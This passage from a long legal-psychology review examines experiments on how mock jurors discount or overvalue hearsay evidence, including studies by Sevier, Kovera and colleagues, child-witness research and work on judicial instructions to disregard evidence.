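The drop in guilt ratings in 2023 was also only roughly a quarter of the drop in the original 2015 experiment, where the average fell from 5.48 to about 3.3 across the hearsay groups. The footage may explain some of the difference, since Sevier does not mention any in the 2015 case. The two samples also came from different platforms, eight years apart. The replication is therefore better evidence that hearsay lowers guilt ratings than of how much it lowers them.

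The 2023 results call for some caution because the 44 people excluded had already read one of the four versions. If those given triple hearsay failed the checks more often because they had the longest chain to follow, the people who remained in that group might have been unusually careful readers. In 2015, participants instead had to answer the comprehension questions correctly before they could continue.

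Neither experiment included a version without the eyewitness account, either, so it is impossible to tell whether triple hearsay still helped the prosecution slightly, made no difference, or did harm by making the case look desperate. In 2015, participants who read triple hearsay put the likelihood of guilt at only 2.51, well below the midpoint of the scale, even though the police had caught the defendant nearby with the right cap and a pocketful of cash. Some of them may have held the weak testimony against the prosecution.

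Sevier replicated his own work with his own materials, so a quirk of the story could have affected both experiments. Other researchers also found the basic preference for live witnesses. Miene and colleagues found it with a different trial on videotape, and Ross and colleagues found it with child witnesses.

### Is the discount only suspicion about the missing witness?

Jurors might discount hearsay because they wonder why the prosecutor did not call the person who saw the crime. If that person is a cashier who works across the road from the courthouse, a juror could reasonably suspect that he would make a bad witness.

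In another of the 2023 experiments, Sevier had participants read about a convenience store theft that a customer had seen and reported to the emergency services. In one version the customer testified and was cross-examined. In another the emergency operator repeated what he had told her, and participants learned that he had since died of unrelated causes, so the prosecutor could not call him. Sevier analysed answers from 118 people across all versions. The eyewitness evidence received an average rating of 5.51 when the customer testified and 4.69 when he had died.

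Jurors therefore seem to discount hearsay even when the declarant's absence is nobody's fault. This result is not very secure, because the difference was significant in Sevier's planned comparison (p = 0.035) but only marginally significant after he adjusted for multiple comparisons.

A third experiment was based on the trial of Sir Walter Raleigh. Participants read about a lord whose fellow plotter had accused him of planning to kill the king. In one version the accuser testified and stuck to his story under cross-examination, and in the other the Crown offered his sworn confession without calling him. The 122 participants whose answers Sevier analysed rated the lord's guilt higher when the accuser testified (5.25 on average) than when the Crown relied on the confession (4.31). Raleigh's prosecutors had feared in 1603 that his accuser, Cobham, would mislead the jury by retracting if he testified,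 but the experiment did not test the effect of a retraction.

In this version the live testimony was better evidence, because the nobleman had maintained his accusation under cross-examination. The stock boy in the 2015 experiment was not cross-examined, and participants still preferred him to the manager, so cross-examination cannot be the only reason that jurors give live witnesses more weight. But none of these experiments compared otherwise identical live witnesses with and without cross-examination, so they do not show how much of the discount for hearsay comes from the lack of it.

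### Psychological distance

Sevier's explanation is that people find evidence less persuasive when its source seems remote. He draws on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. In this theory, something can be psychologically distant because it is far away, lies in the past or future, involves other people, or is hypothetical. People tend to think about nearby things in concrete detail and about distant things abstractly, keeping only their essential features. For example, they might think of the can in front of them as a Diet Coke and of one they will have next month as a drink.

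Hearsay is distant in three of these ways. The cashier spoke to his manager in the past and outside the courtroom, and the jury hears his words from someone else. Sevier infers that jurors will remember his statement in abstract terms that preserve its most important features, including any weaknesses.

He also offers a reason why jurors would then use those weaknesses. Jurors set out to judge the credibility of the witness in front of them, and he suggests that this goal may carry over, without their noticing, to people who are not in the room. He relies on an experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, who asked people to watch a job interview and assess the candidate, either as a waiter or as a crime reporter. A third man interrupted the interview, sometimes politely and sometimes rudely. Although nobody had been asked to assess him, people assessing a waiter liked him more when he was polite,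 and people assessing a crime reporter liked him more when he was rude.

The theory does not clearly predict what the hearsay experiments found. Sevier himself says that neither abstract nor concrete thinking systematically leads people into error, so it is unclear why jurors would find an abstractly remembered statement less convincing. The theory could predict the opposite, because a weakness in hearsay is often a small detail, such as the cashier having left his glasses in the back office, and abstract thinking is supposed to discard small details. Sevier has to assume that jurors treat such a detail as essential. He also acknowledges that researchers have had trouble replicating some of the classic experiments on unconscious influence, a field in which Bargh was a leading figure.

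Sevier's data barely test the explanation. In a separate experiment in the 2015 article, participants reported feeling closer to a bystander who testified than to a store manager whose words the bystander repeated. This supports the assumption that absent declarants seem more remote, but he did not report whether the participants who felt most distant from the manager also gave the manager's statement the least weight. He also did not report any measure of closeness in the experiment with single, double and triple hearsay.

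That experiment has a simpler explanation. Each additional person in the chain makes the stock boy more remote and also increases the risk of error. Anyone who has played Chinese whispers knows this, and could give triple hearsay less weight without feeling that the stock boy was remote. Sevier uses similar reasoning when he describes jurors as suspicious of the "information degradation" in hearsay. The explanations are compatible, since a feeling of remoteness might be how people register the risk of error, but the results would look the same if distance had no effect of its own.

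A study of child witnesses that Sevier cites has the same problem. In 2002, Allison Redlich and colleagues compared two forms of hearsay and found that, before deliberating, jurors who watched a videotape of the child's account were more likely to believe that the child had told the interviewer everything. A videotape makes the child seem closer, but it also preserves the child's exact words and manner of speaking, so jurors had good reason to trust it more.

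To separate distance from the risk of error, researchers would need to change one while holding the other fixed. They could have the manager repeat the same remark in every version of the watch trial, but tell some jurors that the shop was around the corner from the courthouse and others that it was at the far end of the country. The cashier would be equally likely to be mistaken in either shop, so if jurors trusted him less when the shop was far away, distance would be the likely reason.

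## Can jurors tell reliable hearsay from unreliable hearsay?

To weigh hearsay well, jurors have to discount unreliable statements more heavily than reliable ones. Suppose two cashiers each tell a manager that they saw a customer steal. One was standing a metre away and spoke at once, while the other wasn't wearing his glasses and spoke the next day. If cashiers in the first position are right 95 times in 100 and cashiers in the second 55 times in 100, a jury that treats every such report as right 75 times in 100 may be correct on average, but it believes the first cashier too little and the second too much.

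Research on eyewitnesses gives some reason to doubt that jurors can tell reliable hearsay from unreliable hearsay. In the studies Kovera and colleagues reviewed, mock jurors mostly didn't respond to things that make an eyewitness less accurate, such as a long delay before the witness had to recall the event, a robber's disguise or a badly constructed police line-up. Cutler, Penrod and Stuve found the same difficulty among people who had served on real juries. If jurors misjudge eyewitnesses, one might expect them to do even worse with a hearsay declarant, because they can't see that person testify.

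### Witnesses with real memories

In most hearsay experiments the researchers write the testimony, so it is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Kovera and colleagues instead used testimony given from memory. Three graduate students watched part of the film *Anatomy of a Murder*, in which a lawyer meets his client twice. Each student later answered questions on videotape, playing a law clerk who had been at both meetings. One did this a day after watching, one after two days and one after a week.

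Six more graduate students served as the hearsay witnesses. Each watched one clerk's recorded answers while imagining a conversation with a friend. Two students watched each clerk and later answered the same questions, one after a day and the other after a week. The researchers then compared everyone's answers with the film.

| | Events correct | Events left out | Events wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
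| Clerk, after one day | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Clerk, after two days | 20 | 34 | 3 |
| Clerk, after one week | 11 | 46 | 1 |
| Hearsay witnesses, after one day (average) | 13 | 43 | 1 |
| Hearsay witnesses, after one week (average) | 4.67 | 52.67 | 1.67 |

The jurors were 162 undergraduates at the University of Minnesota. They had to decide whether the lawyer was guilty of professional misconduct for manufacturing a defence for a client accused of murder. All of them watched one of the clerks. All but 32 also watched a hearsay witness relay a different clerk's account, so the jurors never saw the declarant. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses or told the jurors how long any witness had waited.

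The jurors nevertheless preferred the hearsay witnesses who had waited only a day. They rated the quality of that testimony 4.62 on average, against 3.07 for witnesses who had waited a week. They also rated the day-old testimony as more useful (4.78 against 3.43) and thought it came from a more accurate memory (4.69 against 3.54). They made no such distinctions among the clerks, even though the best clerk remembered nearly three times as many events as the worst.

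The researchers concluded that jurors are sensitive to the accuracy of hearsay but not of eyewitness testimony, and suggested that jurors might examine hearsay more closely because they distrust it. The jurors did seem to distrust hearsay. In an analysis of roughly 40 of them, they rated the hearsay witness's testimony 4.0 for usefulness, compared with 6.42 for the eyewitness's.

Another explanation is that the week-old hearsay covered far fewer events than any other testimony the jurors heard. Hearsay witnesses remembered fewer than five events after a week, compared with 13 after a day and 11 for the worst clerk. Jurors may accept any account that covers about a dozen or more events and reject one that covers far fewer, whoever gives it. To rule this out, an experiment would have to compare eyewitnesses and hearsay witnesses whose accounts were equally complete.

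The delay also increased the hearsay witnesses' omissions far more than their errors. They averaged one false detail after a day and fewer than two after a week. Jurors needed no special skill to notice when a witness had forgotten most of a conversation, because he had little to say. Lawyers worry more about full, fluent accounts that are false, and this experiment included none.

The jurors' ratings seem to reflect a general impression of the witnesses more than a judgment about their memory. Jurors rated the hearsay witnesses who had waited a day higher for character, a scale that covered honesty and sincerity, than those who had waited a week (6.0 against 5.21), even though waiting longer to answer questions does not make a witness less honest.

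Jurors who watched a good hearsay witness did not reach significantly different verdicts from jurors who watched a poor one. Those who watched the good witness were more satisfied with the evidence (4.11 against 3.24), and about as satisfied as jurors who had heard no hearsay (4.02). A verdict is a cruder measure than a rating, and every juror had also watched a clerk who claimed to have been at the meetings, so a modest difference in trust could easily have left the verdicts unchanged.

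### Did the absent clerk's memory make any difference?

The jurors responded to the delay of the hearsay witness, who was in front of them and whom a lawyer could have questioned. The usual objection to hearsay concerns the declarant. To overcome this objection, the jurors would have needed to trust a relayed account more when it came from the clerk who had remembered 30 events than from the clerk who had remembered 11.

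A table in the article reports no significant effect of "eyewitness" on the rated quality of the hearsay. This looks like an answer, but the label seems to refer to the clerk the jurors watched, not to the absent one. The statistics point that way. The researchers entered the eyewitness, the hearsay witness's delay and the combination of the two into their analysis, and found that the identity of the individual hearsay witness explained a further 14 percent of the variation in the ratings. If "eyewitness" had meant the declarant, the first three entries would already have identified each of the six hearsay witnesses, and there would have been nothing left to explain. (A passage about how much jurors liked the hearsay witnesses uses the word in the other sense, so the article is not consistent.)

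A footnote gives the average quality rating for each hearsay witness, which allows a rough check.

| Declarant's delay (events correct) | Hearsay witness after one day | Hearsay witness after one week |
|---|---|---|
| One day (30) | 4.76 | 2.69 |
| Two days (20) | 3.97 | 2.19 |
| One week (11) | 5.13 | 4.38 |

In each column of the table, the hearsay witness who repeated the least accurate clerk's account got the highest rating. Among the witnesses who had waited a week, the one with the least accurate source scored significantly higher than the one with the most accurate source. Jurors probably don't prefer bad sources, since each rating is for a single graduate student, and a confident manner or a pleasant voice could explain the difference. But nothing in the table suggests that jurors could judge the absent clerk's memory by listening to the person who repeated the account.

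Kovera and colleagues say that jurors could distinguish accurate from inaccurate hearsay witnesses, but this holds only for the witnesses themselves. Jurors in the watch case might well notice that the manager had forgotten half of what his cashier told him. That doesn't mean they could notice that the cashier had been unsure of the man's face.

### What if somebody reveals the declarant's weakness?

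Sevier tested the declarant's side more directly in another of his 2015 experiments. He recruited 687 people online and had them read about a trial for the theft of three CDs from a music shop. The police had arrested a teenager in a red hat and found the CDs on his friends, who wore green hats. A bystander testified that the shop's manager had identified the teenager in the red hat as the thief. The manager did not testify.

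Sevier then planted one of the four testimonial infirmities in the bystander, in the manager or in both. Jurors learned of it when the defence lawyer cross-examined the bystander. In the versions with a flawed manager, the bystander let slip one of these facts:

- the manager had yelled that he had always hated "that kid in the red hat" (insincerity);
- he had a foreign accent and kept correcting himself after saying "green" instead of "red" (ambiguity);
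- he had left his glasses on the counter before going to watch the teenagers (perception);
- he was unsure whether two CDs had gone or three (memory).

The bystander had similar flaws. For example, he had quarrelled with the defendant, or was listening to heavy metal through earphones when the manager shouted.

Jurors did not ignore the weaknesses of the manager, who was not in court. They thought guilt less likely when they learned of a weakness in either the manager or the bystander. On a seven-point scale, they put the likelihood of guilt at 4.45 when they learned of no weakness, 3.88 when the manager had one, 3.64 when the bystander had one and 3.13 when both did. The difference between 3.88 and 3.64 was not statistically significant.

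The group that learned of no weakness also read no cross-examination of the bystander, so some of the drop from 4.45 could come from reading a defence lawyer's challenge to the prosecution's case, regardless of what she uncovered. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the manager's flaws and the bystander's, because the lawyer questioned the bystander in both versions.

The experiment shows that jurors take a declarant's weakness into account once they know about it. This counts against one possible defense of the hearsay rule, that jurors would concentrate on the witness in front of them and forget about the declarant. But the more common worry is that jurors will never learn of the weakness. Sevier's bystander happened to know that the manager had left his glasses behind. A real bystander might not know, and a lawyer can't get from him a fact that only the manager could supply.

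There is also little sign that jurors discounted hearsay more when its weakness was more serious. The four weaknesses had statistically indistinguishable effects. One might expect a manager who wasn't wearing his glasses to hurt the prosecution more than one who can't remember whether he lost two CDs or three. The first may have picked out the wrong boy, while the second may still be certain who took the CDs. But Sevier did not set out to make the four weaknesses equally serious, so nobody knows how large the differences should have been.

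The form of the accusation made no significant difference either. Some jurors read that the manager had shouted that he saw the one in the red hat steal the CDs. Others read that he had remarked calmly, after time to reflect, that he believed the man in the red hat *may* have stolen them. A US court could admit the shout as an excited utterance but would exclude the calm remark. Sevier wanted to test whether jurors treat these two kinds of hearsay differently, but the calm version was also less definite. Jurors who were good at grading hearsay should have given it less weight, unless they thought excitement made the shout less accurate. Most jurors had also just learned of some weakness in the bystander or the manager, which may have hidden any effect of the statement's form.

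### Children who had been led

The most demanding test would have jurors decide which secondhand accounts to trust when the researchers already know how accurate the original declarants were. Maithilee Pathak and William Thompson ran such a test in *From Child to Witness to Jury* (1999). Interviewers questioned children about an event whose facts were known, some neutrally and others suggestively, pushing them towards a particular answer. Adults then relayed what the children had said, and mock jurors judged the relayed accounts.

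Pathak and Thompson concluded that the jurors were "appropriately sensitive to the quality of the information elicited from the children." Sevier quotes this conclusion as evidence that jurors consider how suggestible a declarant is. The finding is better evidence of this than his own CD experiment, because the children's accounts varied in quality for a reason that operates in real investigations, not because the researchers wrote a flaw into the script.

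The jurors' success depended on what the adult repeated. They could not hear an interviewer's tone or watch a child hesitate before agreeing, so any warning had to come from the adult's description of the questions or from contradictions that the suggestions had created in the child's story and the adult passed on. Jurors who hear that a child said something only after repeated prompting have good reason to doubt it, but they may have none if the adult leaves out the prompting.

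That makes the result hard to apply to other trials. In the watch case, the manager might have asked his cashier, "It was the man in the green coat, wasn't it?" and then testified only that the cashier had identified the man. He need not be lying, since people can easily forget how they phrased a question. A defence lawyer could ask him about it, but he is the person least likely to have noticed that his question was leading. The same problem arises in trials where a parent or social worker speaks for a child.

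### Why didn't the lawyer call the witness?

Jurors can also look for clues in the behaviour of the lawyer who offers the hearsay. A prosecutor has usually talked to the declarant or read the police interviews, and jurors have not. If she could call him but chooses not to, she may know something unflattering. Sevier (2012) points out in *Omission Suspicion* that American courts have long reasoned this way. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court said that when a party produces weak evidence when strong evidence is available, the only possible conclusion is that the strong evidence would have hurt it.

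Sevier tested whether jurors think so too. He recruited 120 volunteers around a Midwestern university and gave them a case in which a robber had shot a convenience store clerk and taken $300. A man who said he had seen the robbery rang the emergency services and named the defendant. At trial the emergency operator testified in his place. Some jurors learned that the caller had since died of an unrelated illness. Others learned that the prosecutor could have had the caller testify but wasn't sure the caller would do well under cross-examination.

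Jurors rated the likelihood of guilt at 5.19 on a seven-point scale when the caller had died and at 3.21 when the prosecutor was protecting him. A separate group that heard an eyewitness testify in person gave a rating of 5.22, so in this experiment the dead man's statement was about as persuasive as live testimony. Jurors who heard the hearsay with no explanation of why the caller wasn't testifying gave an average rating of 4.03, and they seem to have suspected the prosecutor a little.

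In 2023 Sevier found the same order in his experiment about the customer who had witnessed a theft. In different versions, the customer testified, had died, or was being shielded from cross-examination by the prosecutor. Jurors rated the strength of the eyewitness evidence at 3.83 when the prosecutor was shielding the customer and 4.69 when the customer had died. That gap was significant in the planned comparison (p = 0.029) but only marginally so after adjustment for multiple comparisons. The effect of motive was less than half as large as in 2012, though one experiment measured guilt and the other the strength of a single piece of evidence.

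Real jurors seldom learn a prosecutor's reasons so plainly. In a follow-up to the 2012 experiment, Sevier conveyed the information indirectly, through the cross-examination of a police officer. In one version, the officer mentioned in passing that the eyewitness had died. In the other, she admitted that he lived and worked nearby and that she had spoken to him that morning, and the prosecutor objected when the defence lawyer asked whether the eyewitness would testify. Jurors picked up on the difference, and their guilt ratings averaged 4.78 in the first version and 2.33 in the second.

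Jurors applied the same suspicion to other lawyers. When a defence lawyer offered the hearsay to show that the eyewitness had named somebody else, 5 of 19 jurors convicted if the eyewitness had died, and 16 of 20 convicted if the lawyer was avoiding calling him to testify. In a civil case about a copied knife, the manufacturer relied on a letter from a confused wholesaler, which a court would have excluded as hearsay. The manufacturer won the votes of 18 of 23 jurors when the wholesaler had died, and 6 of 23 when its lawyers feared that he would make a bad witness.

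These jurors may have been judging the statement's reliability, or they may have been punishing the lawyer for underhand tactics. Sevier ran another follow-up in which the eyewitness always had a criminal conviction. Participants thought using hearsay was much more appropriate when the eyewitness had died than when the prosecutor was avoiding him (5.28 against 3.01). Sevier concludes that jurors react to the lawyer's decision and not to the declarant's credibility. These ratings don't establish that, because people could disapprove of the decision whatever they thought of the eyewitness. The reasons participants gave are more helpful. They cited untrustworthy evidence about six times as often as a wish to punish the prosecutor.

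Jurors have some reason to distrust a witness whose own side won't call him. In the main experiment, though, they went further and judged the caller less moral when the prosecutor kept him out of court than when he had died (3.40 against 5.20). A caller may do badly under cross-examination because he is a liar, but also because he stammers or is frightened of the defendant. Sevier's scenarios don't specify whether the caller was correct, so they can't show whether the 1.8-point drop was too large, too small or about right.

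The same experiment included a second clue that bore directly on accuracy. Half of the jurors who knew why the caller was absent learned his exact words from a recording played by the operator, while the rest learned only the gist, which she gave from memory. A recording removes the risk that the operator misheard, forgot or invented something, and jurors rated it a better substitute for the caller (5.01 against 3.23). Yet it raised their guilt ratings only from 4.03 to 4.38, which was not quite significant. Among jurors who knew that the caller had died, the average guilt rating was slightly lower with the recording (5.00) than with the gist (5.39). In the follow-up with the police officer, the recording made a clear difference (3.92 against 3.19), but a much smaller one than the prosecutor's apparent motive did.

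## When do jurors give hearsay too much weight?

Mock jurors usually discount one adult's report of what another adult saw. This pattern holds less well in trials for child sexual abuse, where a parent, teacher, doctor or police officer often reports what a small child said. In several experiments, jurors convicted at least as readily on the adult's report as on the child's own testimony.

This alone doesn't mean they gave the report too much weight, since an adult's report of what a child said could be as reliable as the child's testimony months later.

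### When an adult speaks for a child

Golding, Sanchez and Sego (1997), in *The believability of hearsay testimony in a child sexual assault trial*, had mock jurors read a summary of a trial in which a girl of six or fourteen accused her uncle of fondling her. In one version the girl testified. In another her mother or teacher reported what she had said, and in a third both the girl and the adult testified. In the last neither did, and the prosecution's only witness was a cousin who said she and the girl had spent the night at the uncle's house.

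*Child Witness Policy* (Marsil, Montoya and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on children's evidence, reports that jurors convicted significantly less often when they heard only from the cousin than in the other three versions, which did not differ significantly from one another. The hearsay therefore influenced verdicts, and jurors showed no sign of discounting it.

A second experiment added a four-year-old girl and used a teacher as the hearsay witness. When the girl testified, about 85 percent of jurors convicted, regardless of her age. When the teacher testified in her place, 95 percent convicted if she was four, 85 percent if she was six and 76 percent if she was fourteen. Marsil and colleagues call the effect of age small, but they infer that a hearsay witness might help get a conviction when the child is very young.

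Tubb, Wood and Hosch (1999), in *Effects of Suggestive Interviewing and Indirect Evidence on Child Credibility*, also found that jurors did not discount hearsay. They gave 232 mock jurors written materials about a trial for indecency with a child. Verdicts did not differ between jurors who read the child's testimony and jurors who read a police officer's report of what the child had said. Verdicts also did not change when the officer added that he found the child credible.

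The 1999 study by David Ross and colleagues included two experiments with opposite results. In the first, jurors watched a videotaped trial and convicted more often on a child's testimony than on her mother's report. In the second, jurors read a summary in which the hearsay witness was the child's mother, doctor, teacher or neighbour. They convicted more often when the mother, doctor or teacher testified than when the child did, but not when the neighbour testified.

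The researchers attribute the difference to the adult's credibility. In the videotaped trial, the defendant was the child's father, and the mother had an obvious motive to lie because she was in the middle of a heated divorce from him. In the written trial, the defendant was a neighbour, and the adults had no such motive. On this account, jurors find the child's accusation more or less convincing depending on whether they trust the adult.

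The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in format. Jurors who read a written summary can't watch the child hesitate, cry or look at the defendant. Format can't be the whole explanation, since Sevier's participants also read their robbery trial and still discounted the store manager's report. A cleaner test would have used the same videotape with and without the divorce.

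### Could the report be better evidence than the testimony?

A doctor's report of a child's accusation could deserve more weight than the child's own testimony in court, because she testifies later than she spoke to the doctor, and usually in front of the man she accuses.

Marsil and colleagues describe an experiment by Douglas Peters in which children watched a man pretend to steal money and then tried to identify him. When they looked at photographs, 75 percent picked the right man and 8 percent wrongly said he wasn't there. When they faced a live line-up that included him, 33 percent picked him and 58 percent said he wasn't there. Kay Bussey and colleagues found that three- and five-year-olds who had seen a man break a valued glass were less likely to tell an interviewer about it if he was in the room.

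A child's earlier, private statement may be more complete than her testimony, so jurors may be right to trust it just as much. None of the trial summaries can show whether this is true, because the researchers invented the accusations.

### What the adult leaves out

The stronger reason to suspect that jurors overvalue hearsay is that adults are poor at remembering how they obtained a child's account. Maggie Bruck and colleagues had mothers interview their young children about a play session, then questioned the mothers three days later. According to Marsil and colleagues, the mothers recalled about 66 percent of the main events but only about 35 percent of the details their children had given. They had particular trouble remembering whether a statement was spontaneous or prompted, and whether they or the child had made it.

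Warren and Woodall (1999), in *The reliability of hearsay testimony*, asked 27 experienced professionals to recall interviews with preschool children immediately after conducting them. The professionals remembered about 80 percent of the major events, but were very poor at recalling how many questions they had asked and what the questions were.

Even investigators who take notes can leave out much of what they said to a child. Michael Lamb and colleagues compared Israeli investigators' supposedly verbatim notes with audio recordings of the same interviews. The investigators almost never misreported what the child had said, but they left out more than half of their own remarks and correctly recorded only about 44 percent of their more focused questions. A jury that heard from such an investigator would get a fairly accurate account of the child's answers but would think the child had given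 them more freely than was true.

In two studies reported in *The Believability of Children and Their Interviewers' Hearsay Testimony*, Warren and colleagues (2002) gave college students an actual interview with a child, an interviewer's verbatim account of it, or an interviewer's summary of what the child had said. The students rated the interviewers as more accurate and truthful than the children. Those who had only the summary rated the interview as better, and the summary sometimes made the children's statements more believable, including false ones.

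This is the most direct evidence of overvaluing in the research on child witnesses, because the students believed some falsehoods more after hearing less about where they came from. The evidence is limited because the effect appeared only sometimes and the study measured students' ratings. Students may also have believed true statements more after hearing the summary, in which case it made them more trusting overall without making them worse at telling true from false.

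Marsil and colleagues find a similar weakness among jurors in Pathak and Thompson's experiment with suggestive interviews. On their reading, the jurors could not judge how much the questioning had influenced the child. Sevier quotes a more favourable reading of the experiment.

Recording interviews with children is an obvious but partial remedy, because it lets jurors hear leading questions but not what somebody told the child beforehand. In *Idaho v. Wright* (1990), the Supreme Court was troubled that a doctor had asked a child leading questions with a preconceived idea of what had happened, but it declined to make recording a condition of admitting statements from such interviews.

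*Children's Out-of-Court Statements* (Goodman and Myers, 2006) describes an experiment that compared children's live testimony with hearsay. A man touched some children on the stomach, nose or neck during a play session, and the researchers told other children, whom he had not touched, to say that he had. A social worker interviewed each child on videotape. The researchers then staged three trials for each child, using 370 jurors from the community in total. The child testified live in one trial, the jurors watched the tape in another, and the social worker described the interview in the third.

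Jurors had difficulty telling true accusations from coached ones in all three, even with the child in the room, so their mistakes can't be blamed on hearsay. They also didn't simply accept what the social worker told them. The project's final report, also called *Children's Out-of-Court Statements* (1999), draws on this experiment, a second with 170 mock jurors and recordings of real interviews, and a survey of people who had served on juries. It concludes that jurors treated adult hearsay witnesses with some scepticism, which made them doubt details of the case and indirectly affected their decisions about guilt.

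Jurors in these trials watched witnesses and then deliberated, which is closer to a real trial than reading a written summary. Their results are therefore stronger evidence than the written experiments on whether jurors discount an adult's report at all. They are less informative about the size of the discount, because it affected judgments of guilt only indirectly.

### Repetition

Most experiments test what happens when an adult testifies instead of the child. In American courtrooms, the adult usually testifies in addition to the child. Marsil and colleagues cite data that John Myers and colleagues collected on 42 jury trials in Sacramento and Phoenix. At least one child testified in every trial, and in 41 of them two or more adults also reported what a child had said.

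In *Felix v. State* (1993), five adults testified after the child: her mother, two psychologists, a paediatrician and a detective. The Nevada Supreme Court held that this much repetition had put the defendants at an unfair disadvantage. A juror who treats the adults as five independent witnesses gives their testimony too much weight, because all five are reporting one child's accusation and will repeat any mistake in it.

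There is little evidence on whether jurors do this. In the 1997 experiment about the uncle, jurors who heard from both the girl and an adult convicted no more often than jurors who heard from only one of them, but that was one adult, not five. Marsil and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment in which, they say, jurors convicted more often when the child's sister and a clinical psychologist both testified in the child's place. But according to the abstract of that experiment, Golding, Alexander and Stewart's *The effect of hearsay witness age in a child sexual assault trial* (1999), each trial had a single main witness, who was the child, a hearsay witness or the psychologist, and jurors supported the child about equally in all three cases. As the abstract describes it, the experiment didn't test repetition.

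### Statements that an expert passes on

Experts often base their opinions on what other people have told them. A psychologist might conclude that a woman suffered prolonged abuse partly because her sister described the husband's violence. Some courts have let such an expert repeat the sister's words if the judge tells jurors to use them only to decide how much weight the expert's opinion deserves, not as evidence that the husband was violent.

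It is hard to see how a juror could follow this instruction, because the sister's account supports the opinion only if it is true. (The Supreme Court relied on much the same point about prosecution experts in *Smith v. Arizona* in 2024.)

Schuller's *Expert Evidence and Hearsay* (1995) tested how jurors treat hearsay that they hear through an expert witness. She assigned each of 100 psychology students, 60 of them women, to one of four versions of a murder trial. The defendant had killed her abusive husband and claimed self-defence, and in every version an expert testified for her about battered woman syndrome. Jurors thought the events in the hearsay were less likely to have happened when they heard about them through the expert than when the information came into the trial independently, but they did not ignore the hearsay completely.

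The hearsay affected verdicts mainly by changing how likely jurors thought those events were, which is the use the rule forbids. It had much less effect through their opinion of the expert's testimony, which is the use the rule allows.

Schuller's result counts against the instruction but not against the jurors' judgement. They gave the second-hand information some weight, but less than when it had independent support, which is roughly what a sensible person would do outside a courtroom. The instruction may have contributed to this caution, or the students may have been wary of hearsay anyway, as jurors were in the robbery experiments.

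### When the judge tells jurors to ignore it

A judge can give an instruction to disregard, which requires jurors to ignore evidence they have already heard, or a limiting instruction, which lets them use it for one purpose but not another. In the customer's lawsuit against the store, for example, a limiting instruction would forbid jurors to use the cashier's words as proof of the theft.

Many judges doubt that evidentiary instructions work. *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (Sklansky, 2013) collects their remarks. Justice Robert Jackson called the assumption that instructions can cure prejudice an "unmitigated fiction", and Judge Learned Hand thought that limiting instructions required a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers. In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), the Supreme Court warned that the "reverberating clang" of wrongly admitted hearsay would drown out weaker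 evidence.

The experiments support a milder view of how much jurors overvalue hearsay. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (1981), Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial that contained inadmissible evidence for conviction, inadmissible evidence for acquittal, or neither. The judge stressed either the defendant's right to a fair procedure or the importance of an accurate verdict. The inadmissible evidence for acquittal made jurors less likely to convict, but neither the inadmissible evidence for conviction nor the judge's emphasis made a significant difference.

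Jurors also misjudged what had influenced them. Those who heard the inadmissible evidence for conviction thought it had affected their verdicts, and those who heard the evidence for acquittal thought it had not. This is a reason to distrust hearsay experiments that ask jurors which evidence mattered most to them, including some that make jurors look sceptical.

Thompson and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence did not change how strong jurors thought the admissible evidence was. This result gives no support to a popular theory of why instructions to disregard evidence fail. According to that theory, jurors build the evidence into a story that affects how they see everything else, and the story remains even if one item is later removed.

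One experiment can easily miss an effect, but *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts towards the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. When a lawyer objected and the judge admitted the evidence anyway, the dispute seemed to make it more prominent. A defence lawyer who unsuccessfully objects to the manager's report of what his cashier said may therefore harm her client.

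Limiting instructions can fail in the same way as the instruction about experts. In *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions* (Wissler and Saks, 1985), mock jurors learned of the defendant's previous conviction and were told to use it only to judge his credibility as a witness, not his guilt. His record didn't affect how credible they found him, but it did affect how often they convicted him. They convicted most often when the earlier crime was the same as the new charge.

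Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply better with an instruction to disregard evidence if the judge gives a reason, but the kind of reason seems to matter. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers found in 1997 that jurors ignored evidence when the judge excluded it as unreliable, but not when he excluded it on a technicality. Pickel's *Inducing jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence* (1995) found that explaining the law did not help with hearsay and backfired with previous convictions. A judge gives jurors a reason to doubt hearsay if he tells them that nobody could question the person who made the statement, instead of just citing Rule 802.

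A more elaborate remedy has had some early success. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested four additions to the usual instruction: making jurors suspicious of why they had heard the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to ignore it, having them commit to ignoring it, and having them write advice for future jurors. The additions worked best together, and in a hypothetical murder trial, jurors who received all four convicted significantly less often than the comparison groups. If they also convicted less often than the comparison group that never heard the inadmissible evidence, as the abstract suggests, the additions did more than cancel the effect of the evidence and may have pushed jurors too far towards acquittal.

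Sklansky reasonably concludes that instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others. But even if jurors ignored the instructions completely, that would not show that they overvalue hearsay. A judge who excludes the cashier's remark tells jurors to give it no weight, even though the remark probably has some value as evidence. A juror who gives it a little weight disobeys the judge but does not necessarily overvalue the remark.

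### Where overvaluing is most likely

Jurors do not seem to overvalue hearsay merely because the hearsay witness is trustworthy. The store manager in Sevier's robbery experiment had no apparent reason to lie, and jurors still discounted his report. The child cases differ because the adult seems more credible than the declarant. Jurors may doubt whether a four-year-old understands what happened to her, but be much less inclined to doubt her teacher.

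A truthful, careful teacher removes most of the risk that somebody has garbled the child's words, but the child may still have been mistaken or have picked up the idea from an adult's question. Jurors who dismiss both risks because they trust the teacher will believe the child too much. The conviction rates in the 1997 experiment fit this explanation, since the teacher's report led to more convictions than the girl's own testimony only when the girl was four. Tubb and colleagues' experiment fits it less well, because the police officer's vouching for the child had no effect.

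The problem is worse when jurors don't know what questions the hearsay witness asked, because those questions may have prompted the statement she reports. In the watch trial, the manager could have asked his cashier a leading question and forgotten it. A respected detective who did the same with a nervous seven-year-old would be more likely to mislead the jury, because jurors would trust him more than they would trust the child.

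## Is the jurors' discount the right size?

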